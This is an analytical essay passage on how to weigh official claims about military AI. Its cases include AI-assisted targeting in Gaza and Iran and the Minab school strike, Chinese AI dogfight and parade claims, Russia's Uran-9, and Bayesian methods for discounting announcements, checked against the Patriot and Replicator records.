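The rejection rate would help tell the cases apart. If officers never reject a correct target, the careful ones reject 8% of proposals and the hurried ones 1%. A 1% rate could also mean the software makes very few mistakes, so an auditor would need an independent measure of its errors. The auditor could get one by slipping known civilian sites into an exercise and counting how many the officers approve. Audit records could also include which images a reviewer opened and which warnings they dismissed.

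| Evidence | Gaza, from 2023 | Iran, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent on each target | About 20 seconds, according to unnamed officers | No figure published |
| Share of proposals that reviewers rejected | No figure published | No figure published |
| Software's error rate | About 10%, according to unnamed officers | None for the war; about 40% in earlier tests |
| Audit records | None published | None published |

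The 40% comes from US military tests of Maven's object recognition. As of 2024 it was right about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to Tech Brew's *The automated war machine goes into hyperdrive*. The software may have improved since. If it had not, human reviewers would have had many errors to catch, making the time they had for review even more important.

Critics of the assurance also lack figures. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment called the time officers have to review targets "exceedingly small" but did not say how small (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). At a congressional hearing in September 2026, witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The Pentagon could test that warning against its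 own records without naming any targets.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Counts of the dead, most of them children, range from about 150 to 182. President Trump blamed Iran, but by 11 March a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible, according to The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026).

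Investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April, Egypt Independent reported, and an official attributed the delay that followed to the need to examine failures going back years. In July, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported that members of Congress wanted the findings released. The Pentagon had still not released them in late November, so most of what outsiders know about the causes comes from unnamed officials.

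Those officials agree that the target data were out of date. The school had once shared a compound with an Iranian Revolutionary Guard base. Satellite images show that by 2016 a fence separated the two and the school had its own entrance, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). In 2019 an American analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a tool that wasn't linked to the official target database. That database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

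Outdated data cannot be the whole explanation. The Decoder cites a report that the imagery behind the strike was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. But images from 2018 already showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch, according to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese account of American reporting on the inquiry. If both dates are right, even the old imagery showed signs of a school, and nobody acted on them.

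Two later reports explain why the mistake survived. In July, three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings in the target-development software to re-verify old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency". In September, Bloomberg reported that investigators had also found too much reliance on AI. Some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, according to 凤凰网. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence. The reports are compatible if the warnings appeared in a different program from Maven, or if some staff never saw them.

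Palantir's reply may describe its contract accurately. It is also a modest account of a product the company sells as a way to bring all of a commander's information together. A buyer could easily have assumed that such a product would detect a ten-year-old entry.

### Who blames the data and who blames AI

Most specialists attribute the strike to people and old data. Human Rights Watch, in *Iran* (2026), said the outdated intelligence suggested that the United States had not taken all feasible precautions. RUSI called the strike a "human – not machine – error", although it thought AI tools were almost certainly involved in tracking the target, modelling the strike or choosing the weapon. Former military officials and others told Albergotti (*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, 2026) that the compound was probably on a list analysts had compiled over decades. Albergotti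 added that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, since even an internet search could have revealed the school.

Others blamed AI on weaker evidence. When Futurism asked whether AI had a role, the Pentagon refused to confirm or deny it. Truthdig's *Palantir’s ‘Workflow’ of AI-Directed Death* treated the official silence about Maven as a sign that it was involved, but the Pentagon says little about how it chose any of its targets. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) accurately listed staffing cuts and old imagery among the causes, but the headline mentions only AI, and the Pentagon has not formally blamed anything.

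Klare wrote that, according to a preliminary assessment, somebody had added the school to an "AI-generated target list" without adequate supervision. Other accounts do not establish this. The compound entered the database well over ten years ago, before Project Maven began in 2017, so Maven cannot have put it there. Maven could still have moved it from there to the list for the first day of bombing.

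On present evidence, people, not AI, probably mistook a school for a naval base. Some of their colleagues then relied on software for a check that it did not perform. They overestimated what Maven could do, as outsiders do when they believe an exaggerated announcement.

### Credit for speed, blame for error

Within two days in March, American officials gave very different impressions of how much AI mattered. On 11 March, the day of Cooper's video, The New York Times reported that officials thought "new technology" was unlikely to have caused the school strike, which they attributed to "human error in wartime". On 12 March Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, told a Palantir conference that handling a target from start to finish in Maven was "revolutionary", according to Klare. The same day, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether Maven had been used to identify the school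 as a target, Air Force Times reported.

These were different officials, and each may have been sincere. The inquiry was still under way, and investigators had examined whether AI models or other data-processing programs were at fault, according to Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*. But anyone who followed both stories would have concluded that AI sped up the campaign while people were responsible for its mistakes.

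Officials can defend the "human error" account by pointing out that the school came from an old list and that analysts had chosen it as a target years earlier. But most of the first day's thousand targets probably came from old lists too, so by the same reasoning AI deserves little credit for choosing them. It may still deserve credit for matching weapons to targets quickly, but then it also helped to send missiles to the school quickly.

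A good reply to all this is that responsibility does belong to people. Rebecca Crootof, a law professor at the University of Richmond, argues in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (2026) that blaming the technology would be a mistake because the Pentagon's process for choosing targets was at fault. Crootof recalls that the department hired about 166 people under the previous administration to reduce harm to civilians and has since eliminated their posts. Software cannot stand trial or compensate a family, so officials who blamed it would in effect be excusing themselves. Downey (2025) sees this opposite danger in the Israeli case, arguing in *The alibi of AI* that AI helps to exonerate those who wage war.

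Crootof is right about responsibility, but how much the software contributed is a separate question. A commander can be fully to blame for relying on a program that shaped most of the decision. People have confused the two questions before. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. O'Connor recalls that investigators blamed errors by an overwhelmed crew. Crootof writes that the ship's combat system had marked the airliner with a fighter's symbol, and that the crew trusted the symbol over contradictory data. Both accounts can fairly be described as "human error", but an engineer would learn only from Crootof's that the display needed changing.

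A military may also not know how much its software contributes to mistakes, and if it doesn't look for errors, it can sincerely report that it has found few. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards". According to +972, the IDF stopped assessing the results of strikes on junior militants.

### Admissions against interest

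An admission against interest usually deserves more trust than a boast or a denial. How much more depends on whether the speaker knows the facts, whether the admission really harms the speaker, and whether another audience rewards the speaker for it. A small admission can also protect a larger interest. For example, an official who concedes that an analyst overlooked a fence may be defending a software programme worth billions of dollars.

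In March, officials speaking about Minab admitted that an American missile hit the school but said new technology was not to blame. The admission contradicted their own president, and it was supported by video and debris that pointed to a Tomahawk, which neither Iran nor Israel has, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The claim about technology suited a department that was investing heavily in AI, and the credibility of the admission does not make that claim more credible. The September finding about overreliance on Maven runs against the department's interest and followed months of further inquiry, so it deserves more weight, although it too comes from unnamed officials.

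The Israeli officers' admissions were more personal. One said he had "zero added value as a human" when he approved targets, which comes close to confessing that he did not do his job. Anonymity removed most of the risk of speaking, and some officers may have spoken because they opposed the war. But they should have known how long they spent on each name. The IDF, which has the records, has denied their general account without publishing a different figure for that time.

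Crootof treats Anthropic's warning to the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons as an especially credible admission. Contractors normally have every reason to praise what they sell, and Anthropic kept to its position even though it led to the Pentagon's supply-chain label. But Anthropic also sells to businesses and recruits researchers who may value caution, so the warning was not purely against its interest. The warning is good evidence that Anthropic believed Claude was unfit to control weapons, but it does not show how often Claude would have chosen the wrong target.

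## Announcements from states that allow little outside checking

American auditors, courts, legislators and reporters have challenged many official claims about weapons, though often years after the claims were made. China, Russia and North Korea have no independent auditor or legislature that can demand test records, and the state controls most of the press that covers their armed forces.

When outsiders can check little, a state has reason to bluff for a much smaller gain, because a false claim probably won't be exposed. Foreign audiences can work this out and may believe the claim less, which reduces what the state gains by bluffing.

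Outsiders therefore rely on other evidence, most of it not produced to impress them.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it usually leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | That an aircraft exists, its size and where it is | Whether it is a mock-up, and what its software can do |
| Wreckage | That a force used a weapon, and what parts it contains | Whether software or an operator guided the attack |
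| Procurement notices | What a military wants to buy | Whether anyone delivered it, and whether it works |
| Technical papers | The method and some of the test conditions | Failed tests that the researchers left out, and secret work |
| Internal criticism | Faults that the promoters do not mention | Whether engineers have since fixed them |

### Chinese claims about air combat

On 12 June 2021 the PLA Daily, the newspaper of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA), reported that a pilot named Fang Guoyu had fought an AI opponent in a flight simulator. Tate's *Chinese air force applying artificial intelligence to air combat training* describes Fang as an experienced pilot who had won an air-combat assessment. The War Zone's *Chinese Pilots Are Also Dueling With AI Opponents In Simulated Dogfights* adds details from the state-run Global Times. Pilots found the program easy to beat at first,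 but it improved as it gathered data from each session. Fang once beat it narrowly with a carefully planned tactic, and the program used the same tactic to beat him in the next session.

The claim is an anecdote about one pilot, with no overall score. It is also unclear whether the program received the exact position of Fang's aircraft, as the winner of DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials had. *AI-Piloted Fighter Jets* (Schneier, 2021) quoted a CSET assessment that found the claim plausible but advised caution about Chinese state media and noted that the PLA apparently used the program only for training.

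The military newspaper article that reported Fang's defeat was promoting the simulator, and it explained that such an opponent forces pilots to invent new tactics. A top pilot's loss made the training system look good, so reporting it did the PLA little harm, though it may look like an admission against interest.

The claim of a live victory over a human pilot came from a journal paper, *Air combat maneuver decision-making test based on deep reinforcement learning* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023). The journal received the paper on 8 October 2022, so the flight took place before AI agents first flew the American X-62A that December. According to the South China Morning Post's *AI pilot beats human in landmark real-life dogfight, Chinese military researchers report*, the test involved two small drones, one flown by AI and the other by a human pilot on the ground. The human made the first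 move and later dived to lure the AI into a crash, but could not shake it off. The team stopped the fight after about 90 seconds.

The AI ran on a small Nvidia computer, a Jetson TX2, and made 1,000 decisions a second. The agent that won AlphaDogfight adjusted its controls only about ten times a second, so that rate does not measure skill. The AI also used data from sensors "on board the aircraft or from the ground", so it may have received its opponent's position from a ground station. The human pilot flew without the view and physical sensations of a cockpit. The newspaper described one fight and did not report how many others took place, and an evenly matched program would win a single fight half the time.

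The team made some large claims of its own, predicting an era in which AI would be "king" of air combat and writing that aircraft able to make their own decisions could "completely outperform humans" in reaction speed. But it acknowledged that limited computing power on an aircraft could badly weaken an AI pilot, that the real world is less predictable than a simulator, and that the AI still had to be trained on a large computer on the ground. It concluded that the fight had proved "engineering feasibility", which is a reasonable description of a successful test with small drones.

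Foreign publications exaggerated the result further. Flying's *AI-Powered Pilot Dominates Human Rival in Aerial Dogfight* called it the first such victory "in history", although it mentioned the small drones. TweakTown's *AI-powered fighter pilot beats humans in real dogfight for the first time* said the AI had competed against "human fighter pilots" and won the contest in 90 seconds, when its opponent was one person with a remote control. China's government did not have to make this claim itself, and a reader could have corrected it from the published test conditions.

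The same thing happened with a simulation in March 2025. Researchers at a Chinese engineering institute tested software that predicts an F-15's next move from small movements of its rudder and elevators. The Star's *China's red-eye AI just killed human pilots' last hope to win* (2025) reported the test, but only a long series of real fights could justify that headline. In a real fight, the software would need a camera that could see a rudder move on a distant, fast-turning jet.

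An earlier paper from the centre that ran the drone trial reported a program that learned thousands of times faster than comparable American technology, according to the South China Morning Post. The researchers tested it in a simulated fight between a drone and a jet. Faster learning saves computer time but does not show that the finished program flies better.

Two members of the 2023 team, Zhang Sheng and Huang Jiangtao, later co-wrote a more sober paper, *Intelligent flight control test of unmanned aerial vehicle* (Quan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). It also describes a drone test, and it identifies lack of confidence in "black box" neural networks as the main obstacle to practical use. Three years after the victory over a human pilot, the researchers were still trying to show that such a network could be trusted to fly the aircraft.

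### The parade of September 2025

On 3 September 2025, China displayed a row of combat drones at a military parade in Beijing. Pictures in The Aviationist's *China's New UCAVs Come into Full View at Parade* (2025) show six of them on trucks. One was the GJ-11, a stealthy drone that analysts already knew, and another resembled China's older Wing Loong strike drones. The rest were new to the public.

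Outsiders could check the airframes fairly well. According to The War Zone's *China Unveils Large Unmanned Stealth Fighter Design During Military Parade*, satellites had photographed some of the designs beforehand, and the military had covered them with tarpaulins at rehearsals. An observer estimated from later satellite images that two of the drones were about as large as the J-10, a crewed Chinese fighter. Engineers can also estimate how fast and stealthy an aircraft might be from the shape of its wings and air intakes in photographs.

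A drone on a truck may be a mock-up, and even a real one may never have flown. A fly-past would have shown that it could fly, but not that it could do so without a remote pilot. The parade therefore provided no direct evidence about the drones' AI, which FlightGlobal's *Inside the PLA's push for collaborative combat aircraft* considers the real area of competition.

A drone's resemblance to a foreign model can also mislead observers about what it can do. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Chinese Parade Emphasizes Operational Fifth-Gen Fighters, Unmanned Aircraft* quotes the analyst J. Michael Dahm, who thinks China is working on five drones, known as Types A to E, that would fly alongside crewed jets. The article describes one drone in the parade as an apparent clone of Boeing's Ghost Bat. Engineers can copy a wing from photographs but not the aircraft's software, and the Ghost Bat itself relied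 on a fighter crew to find its target in its 2025 missile test.

Type C was missing from the parade. It may have been too secret to show, unfinished or simply left out, and an outsider cannot tell which from its absence alone.

Some analysts drew stronger conclusions from the parade. In a commentary for NIDS, the research institute of Japan's defence ministry, Aita took it as a sign that the use of crewed jets to direct drones was becoming a reality. Aita pointed to the J-20S, a two-seat stealth fighter whose second crew member could control several drones with help from AI. The second seat is fair evidence of what China intends, because it takes up space and weight that could otherwise be used for fuel. Aita also relied on Chinese officials' statements that the jet can act as a hub for battlefield data, which themselves need checking.

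### What the PLA buys and what its experts write

A military has to tell its suppliers what it wants, and some of these requests are public. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They focused on command, intelligence and targeting, and found requests for software to help choose targets, detect American ships and submarines, and predict unrest from news and social media.

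One notice sought a system that could control more than 80 airborne assets at once over distances of more than 200 miles. A military that requests such a system probably lacks it or wants a better one than it has, so an alarming headline about a Chinese drone swarm could exaggerate what the notice shows. Most of the notices offered small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests experiments, and the researchers found no requests for major weapons. The total of 9,000 includes virtual-reality equipment and factory automation, so it is not a count of military AI systems.

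These notices are harder to fake than a parade, since a false request would attract useless bids and waste the PLA's time. Probasco and colleagues found them "strikingly explicit" about sensitive capabilities, probably because the PLA wanted to reach commercial companies outside the traditional arms industry. But the PLA could easily hide a few decoys among thousands of real notices, and the notices leave out any classified purchases.

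The notices are no longer online, and the researchers left out citations to individual documents because of their sensitivity. Other analysts can ask the researchers about sources but cannot look up a quotation themselves. Checking the PLA's claims therefore depends partly on trusting CSET.

*China's AI Arsenal* (2026), a CSET essay in *Foreign Affairs*, discusses the parade alongside such notices. According to The Decoder, the three researchers found that the PLA was testing AI for uncrewed combat vehicles, cyber defence, ship tracking and target detection. This supports the view that the drones on the trucks are part of a broad and serious effort, but it doesn't show that any of them can fight without a remote pilot.

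American researchers also write for an audience. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick used the notices to argue for tighter export controls shortly before a congressional committee was due to discuss them in April 2026. The notices show that the PLA wants advanced American chips, but the 2023 drone trial is weaker support for new controls because it used a modest Nvidia module that the existing export ban did not cover.

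Chinese experts also write for one another about problems with military AI. Bresnick (2024), in *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, read 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and found 59 that discussed obstacles. PLA officers and researchers wrote 20 of these, and people in the defence industry wrote 16. The writers worried about poor military data, weak sensors, inadequate testing standards and communications that might fail in a major war. Many thought the PLA was behind the United States, and some warned that untrustworthy AI could kill civilians or Chinese troops.

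These articles deserve more weight than a parade commentary, because their authors had little reason to mislead fellow specialists. Because criticizing the PLA can damage a career, Bresnick counted recommendations, such as advice to build better sensors, as evidence of weakness. This is reasonable but probably overcounts weaknesses, since experts in a country with excellent sensors would also recommend better ones. Researchers may also gain from describing a gap, because it can help them get funding.

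Censorship could bias the sample the other way by removing the harshest articles. Even PLA authors may not know about the most secret systems. The articles are good evidence of what Chinese specialists worried about in 2022, but much weaker evidence of what the PLA can do now.

### The Uran-9 in Syria

The Uran-9 is a Russian ground robot the size of a small tank, armed with a 30 mm cannon, machine guns and missiles. An operator controls it by radio, although its designers hoped to make it more autonomous. It impressed foreign observers when Russia unveiled it, and in 2018 Russian officials announced that they had used it in Syria.

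Some outsiders doubted this. SOFREP, an American military news site, pointed out that nobody had reported seeing a Uran-9 in combat there, even though Russia wanted publicity to help sell the robot abroad. The analyst Samuel Bendett told the site that such tests should have attracted a lot of Russian media attention. The doubt was sensible, but it is more likely that the trial went unpublicized because it had gone badly.

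Defence Blog's *Syrian combat trials expose flaws in Russia's unmanned mini-tank* reports that Andrei Anisimov, a researcher at a Russian defence ministry institute, described the trial at a St Petersburg conference held on 3–6 April 2018. *Russian Ground Battlefield Robots* (Bendett, 2018) sets out the findings in detail.

| | Design or expectation | Result in Syria |
|---|---|---|
| Control range | Up to 3 km | 300–500 m among low-rise buildings |
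| Radio control | Continuous | 17 losses of up to a minute and 2 of up to 1.5 hours |
| Cannon | Fire on the move | Fired only when stationary, with delays and failures |

The robot achieved between a tenth and a sixth of its intended range, which would have forced the operator dangerously close to the fighting. Anisimov did not give the hours of operation, so readers cannot calculate a failure rate from the 19 losses of control. But a robot that stops responding for an hour and a half is useless in battle, and such an outage also suggests that it could do little on its own when the radio failed.

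A promotional video from a Russian test range had shown the Uran-9 firing its machine guns on the move but its cannon only while standing still, as Bendett noticed afterwards. The range was a large, open field, where radio signals travel much further than they do between buildings. Observers who had asked what the video left out might have predicted two of the three problems in the table.

Anisimov could give such a talk because the ministry's suppliers wanted to sell robots, while the army needed robots it could fight with. Bendett thought the criticism, if accurate, might reflect the ministry's attitude to Russian arms makers. A closed state can therefore produce frank criticism when one part of it buys from another, but officials can stop that criticism from being published at any time.

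In January 2019 Vladimir Dmitriev, the head of the arms maker Kalashnikov, told state media that the Russian army had adopted the Uran-9, according to Task & Purpose. Nine months might have been enough to repair the suspension and improve the cannon, but no public test showed that engineers had solved the radio problem. UNITED24 Media, an outlet backed by the Ukrainian government, later reported that a Uran-9 had broken down before it saw combat. This report needs as much caution as Dmitriev's statement, because Ukraine is at war with Russia and has a reason to ridicule its weapons.

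### Wreckage in Ukraine and drones in North Korea

Wreckage provides a firmer check on some Russian claims. ZALA, a drone maker in the Kalashnikov group, had advertised AI that recognizes and classifies objects in real time. In March 2022, photographs from Kyiv showed a damaged but largely intact KUB, a ZALA drone that explodes when it hits its target. The photographs were strong evidence that Russia was using the KUB in the war. But an operator can also give the drone a target's coordinates, and a photograph cannot show whether it was using those or AI.

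Examining the computer in a drone's wreckage can help test a claim that the drone chose its target by itself. If the computer was too weak for image recognition, the claim is false, but a powerful computer would show only that the claim might be true.

Outsiders have even less evidence for judging North Korea's claims. In March 2025 state media reported that Kim Jong Un had watched tests of attack drones equipped with AI, and published photographs of drones hitting targets. At another drone test that September, Kim called for faster development of AI. The photographs are some evidence that the drones can fly and explode, but not that software steered them. There is no publicly known wreck, test record or technical paper that would show whether it did.

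The claim could still be true in a modest sense. Software that keeps a camera locked on an object is widely available, and a state newspaper could accurately call it AI. A forecaster would go too far by rejecting the claim entirely or by concluding that North Korea has drones that find their own targets.

### Do closed states exaggerate more?

Closed states run less risk of exposure, so one would expect them to exaggerate more. Counting known cases cannot settle whether they do, because open states uncover a larger share of their own exaggerations. Suppose an open state exaggerates in 30 of 100 announcements and its auditors and reporters expose half of those exaggerations, while a closed state exaggerates in 60 of 100 and outsiders expose one in ten. The public would know of 15 cases in the open state and 6 in the closed one, although the closed state exaggerated twice as often.

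Governments and contractors can have reasons to exaggerate or to stay silent. Bendett wrote that Russian contractors were "not that different" from American ones in sometimes talking up their products before they had proof. American programmes also have to win money from Congress in public, which gives them an incentive for publicity that a Chinese programme may lack. A government that needs less public support can more easily stay silent about a system that works, so outsiders may underestimate its secret programmes while overestimating the systems it shows in parades.

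Open states also withhold results. GZERO Media's *The military jet that acts alone* noted that the US military did not say who won the X-62A's dogfights. The Chinese researchers, who worked at a PLA research institute, named the winner of their drone fight and described how it went. The American test was far harder, with full-size jets and people on board, and the Pentagon published more about the aircraft and the number of flights.

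## How far a forecaster or an adversary should discount

A reader can decide how much to discount each announcement by using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for changing a probability when new evidence arrives. The rule requires the reader to consider how often a sender without the capability would have made the same announcement. This works better than halving every claim, which is simple but treats a press release the same as a hard public trial.

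### Bayes' rule in odds form

The odds on a claim are the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it is false, so a 10% chance means odds of 1 to 9. The rule is

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose a forecaster wants to know whether a new combat drone is ready for fielding, meaning that ordinary units could soon use it regularly. If one in ten comparable drones is ready, the starting estimate is 10%. The maker then issues a press release. If makers do this for 60% of ready drones and 40% of unready ones, the likelihood ratio is 60/40, or 1.5. The release raises the odds that the drone is ready from 1:9 to 1.5:9, a probability of about 14%.

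| Evidence | Probability if ready | Probability if not ready | Likelihood ratio | Estimate, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press release | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 14% |
| Published success in a trial under conditions set by an opponent | 50% | 5% | 10 | 53% |
| Boast from a state that tends to hide what is ready | 30% | 40% | 0.75 | 8% |

The successful trial is strong evidence that the drone is ready, but the odds that it is ready are still only slightly better than even. Of 100 such drones, 10 are ready and 90 are not. Five of the ready ones will produce a successful trial, and so will four or five of the others, because there are so many more of them.

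In the last row, the boast lowers the estimate because this state usually keeps quiet about drones that work. Silence must therefore raise it, but only from 10% to about 11%. An analyst who treats every silence from a secretive state as a sign of hidden strength is claiming to know far more about its habits than we assume here.

All these probabilities are judgements, so it helps to try others. If makers issued press releases for only 20% of unready drones, the ratio would be 3 and the estimate 25%. A forecaster who can't choose between ratios of 1.2 and 3 should give a range of 12% to 25%.

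A common error is to count repeated reports as separate evidence. Five newspapers that rewrite the same press release provide only one piece of evidence. A reader who multiplied by 1.5 for each article would reach 46% despite learning nothing new after the first.

### Six questions about an announcement

Outsiders can seldom measure a likelihood ratio, but they can often tell whether it should be high or low.

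| Question | Answer that raises the ratio | Answer that lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| Who set the conditions? | The customer, an opponent or an outside body | The developer |
| Did the sponsor publish its failures? | It announced the number of attempts in advance and reported them all | It published only successes |
| Was the opponent free to adapt? | It could jam, deceive and change tactics between rounds | It flew a fixed course or existed only in software |
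| Who gains if people believe the claim? | The sender's rivals or critics | The sender, through a budget or an order |
| Could anyone check it? | Outsiders saw the test or can inspect the records | The sender holds all the evidence |
| Did a contract or a unit follow? | A buyer paid for results and a unit trained with the system | Only another demonstration followed |

The six questions are better used to choose one overall ratio and to explain that choice to someone who disagrees. Assigning a ratio to each answer and multiplying all six would be a mistake, because the answers overlap. For example, a customer who sets the conditions will usually also see the failures.

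Who gains from a claim matters most when a company makes it. Lindelauf and Meerveld (2025), in *Building Trust in Military AI Starts with Opening the Black Box*, write that firms tend to sell "ideas, prototypes, and concepts" rather than finished, mission-ready systems. Both work at the Dutch defence ministry's centre for data science and recommend that armed forces build up that kind of in-house expertise, so they have an interest too. But they also describe technical problems from their own research, such as how a drone swarm should divide up tasks against an enemy, which they say has no optimal solution.

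Contracts vary in how much they reveal. In June 2026 the US Air Force ordered software for its new collaborative combat aircraft (CCA), uncrewed jets meant to fly alongside crewed fighters. It agreed to pay the full licence fee only if the software proves useful in combat roles and satisfies its operators, according to its *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*. A supplier that expected its software to fail would find these terms less attractive, so accepting them is some evidence of confidence. An ordinary purchase is weaker evidence. In June 2026 GAO reported that an Army programme had produced nearly 10,000 augmented-reality headsets that do not meet soldiers' needs. They will go into storage, except for some that the Army may use for testing.

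A single announcement can also be strong evidence for one claim and nearly worthless for another. Stassis (2026), in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*, reported that one of these drones had launched an AIM-120 missile at a digital target over the Mojave Desert. The likelihood ratio is enormous for the claim that the drone can release a missile from its internal weapons bay, because it could hardly have made the launch otherwise. The ratio is probably close to 1 for the claim that its software can win a fight against an enemy who jams and deceives it, since a digital target in secluded airspace does neither. Readers should therefore write down the exact claim before they choose a ratio.

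### Successes make the news

Sponsors decide which tests the public hears about, and they mostly announce successes. The trial in the first table has a likelihood ratio of 10 only if there was a single attempt. Suppose the sponsor holds up to ten trials in private and publishes the first success. A ready drone, which succeeds in 50% of trials, will almost certainly succeed at least once, but an unready drone, which succeeds in 5%, has a 40% chance of doing so. The ratio drops from 10 to about 2.5 and the estimate from 53% to 22%, although the published video would be the same.

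Selection also works across programmes. If 20 unready drones each get one trial with a 5% chance of success, one will succeed on average. Newspapers will cover that one, and readers who rely on the coverage won't know about the other 19.

The public record probably contains a much larger share of drones' flight failures than of their errors of judgement, because crashes are harder to hide. In April 2026 a YFQ-42A crashed in California shortly after take-off. Test flights stopped for about six weeks and resumed with a software fix, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*. But a drone that mistakes an airliner for a bomber in a test leaves no wreckage. A forecaster who counts reported accidents may therefore wrongly conclude that the software rarely misjudges a target.

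The best remedy is for sponsors to announce a trial before they know the result, as DARPA did with AlphaDogfight, so that a missing result is itself evidence. Otherwise, a forecaster can at least ask how many similar programmes exist and how many no longer have public updates.

### The Patriot's score in 1991

Old claims that auditors later examined can help a forecaster choose realistic ratios. During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired about 80 modified Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia. American Patriot missiles were fired to intercept most of them, and on television they seemed to succeed. Hildreth (1992), in *Evaluation of U.S. Army Assessment of Patriot Antitactical Missile Effectiveness*, recalls that President Bush praised a near-perfect record in a speech to factory workers at Raytheon, the Patriot's maker. After the war, the missile's reputation helped justify requests for more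 funding for the Patriot and missile defence in general.

The Army later gave more modest success rates of over 80% in Saudi Arabia and over 50% in Israel, or about 70% overall. *Operation Desert Storm* (Davis, 1992), GAO's testimony to Congress that April, traced these figures to two main documents. One was a spreadsheet of telephone reports from the units, which the officer responsible had never meant as an analysis of performance. In several cases, operators had reported destroying more warheads than the number of missiles Iraq had launched.

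The other document was a draft laboratory report on damage in Saudi Arabia. It covered about a third of the engagements there and relied on one engineer, who spent 24 days in the country and often reached a site after others had filled in the crater. The draft counted a warhead as destroyed in the air unless somebody had found damage on the ground, but some units had not looked for any.

This method would have given a mediocre missile a high score. Suppose Patriots stopped 40% of the warheads and nobody looked for damage in half of the failures. The method would count those failures as successes and report 70%. It would also report 70% if Patriots had stopped 70% of the warheads and somebody had checked every case. The Army's figure alone could not show which rate was true.

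Definitions of success also mattered. The Army counted it as a success if a Patriot pushed a warhead outside the defended area, while an Israeli assessment counted any explosion on the ground as a failure. Hildreth found that the Army had printed radar data for only about a fifth of the warheads it claimed to have destroyed. The data showed a Patriot detonating at its target in only one case.

GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (September 1992) found strong evidence of a destroyed target, such as Patriot fragments embedded in a Scud, in about 9% of cases. Another 16% had weaker support, such as radar data showing a Patriot passing close by. In the other three-quarters of cases, nobody could show what had happened, and some of those Patriots may have hit. Because the 9% measures the quality of the records, it should not replace the Army's 70%, but the audit should have left readers with a lower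 estimate and much less certainty.

The Patriot's critics also had weak evidence. One professor argued that it had destroyed no warheads, relying heavily on 140 videos by television crews. Experts told GAO (1992) that such videos were not reliable enough to count hits and misses, partly because they lack depth and have poor image quality. Footage from the same crews had led viewers during the war to believe that the missile almost never failed.

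Six years after the Gulf War, GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1997) found that many claims by manufacturers and the Pentagon about the F-117 stealth aircraft, Tomahawk missiles and laser-guided bombs were overstated, misleading, inconsistent with the data or impossible to verify. Auditors tend to examine expensive and disputed weapons, so claims in general probably fail less often than their findings suggest. The findings are a better guide to the most important claims, which are often about such weapons.

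### Replicator and the meaning of "fielded"

In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones and vessels within two years to offset China's larger forces. Replicator proved hard to judge, even though a promise with a number and a date is easier to test than a claim about performance.

Officials sounded confident throughout. The deputy defence secretary who had launched the plan said in August 2024 that it was on track, according to Responsible Statecraft. In June 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Congress that it had "made enormous strides" towards fielding "multiple thousands" of systems. When the deadline came that August, an official spoke of a "successful transition" to the armed services but declined to give figures, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD touts ‘successful transition’ for Replicator initiative* (2025).

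T.S. Allen, who had run the first phase of the programme until that summer, said that his team had delivered hundreds of drones and that thousands more were on contract. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) also attributes the figure of hundreds to a former official. Since "multiple thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds" means fewer than 1,000, the Pentagon had probably delivered less than half of the minimum by the deadline. The Washington Times (2025) noted that the exact number is classified.

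Supporters could still claim success by restating the goal. Maher (2025), in *Former Replicator-1 chief says 'mission accomplished' amid mass drone fielding deadline*, described the goal as to "procure" thousands of drones, which drones on contract might satisfy, but the original goal was to field them. Others told The Washington Times that the real aim had been to change how the Pentagon buys weapons. That may be an achievement, but it can't be counted and wasn't the original target.

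At least one expert had predicted the delay. In October 2023 the analyst Bill Greenwalt told Congress that the Pentagon's purchasing system was "simply not capable" of such a timetable except in very limited circumstances. He could predict this from the system's history, without secret information about drones. Even a full delivery would have been little evidence of progress in AI, because some of the drones were existing models and the Congressional Research Service thought that swarms that coordinate their own actions would probably need further advances in AI or communications.

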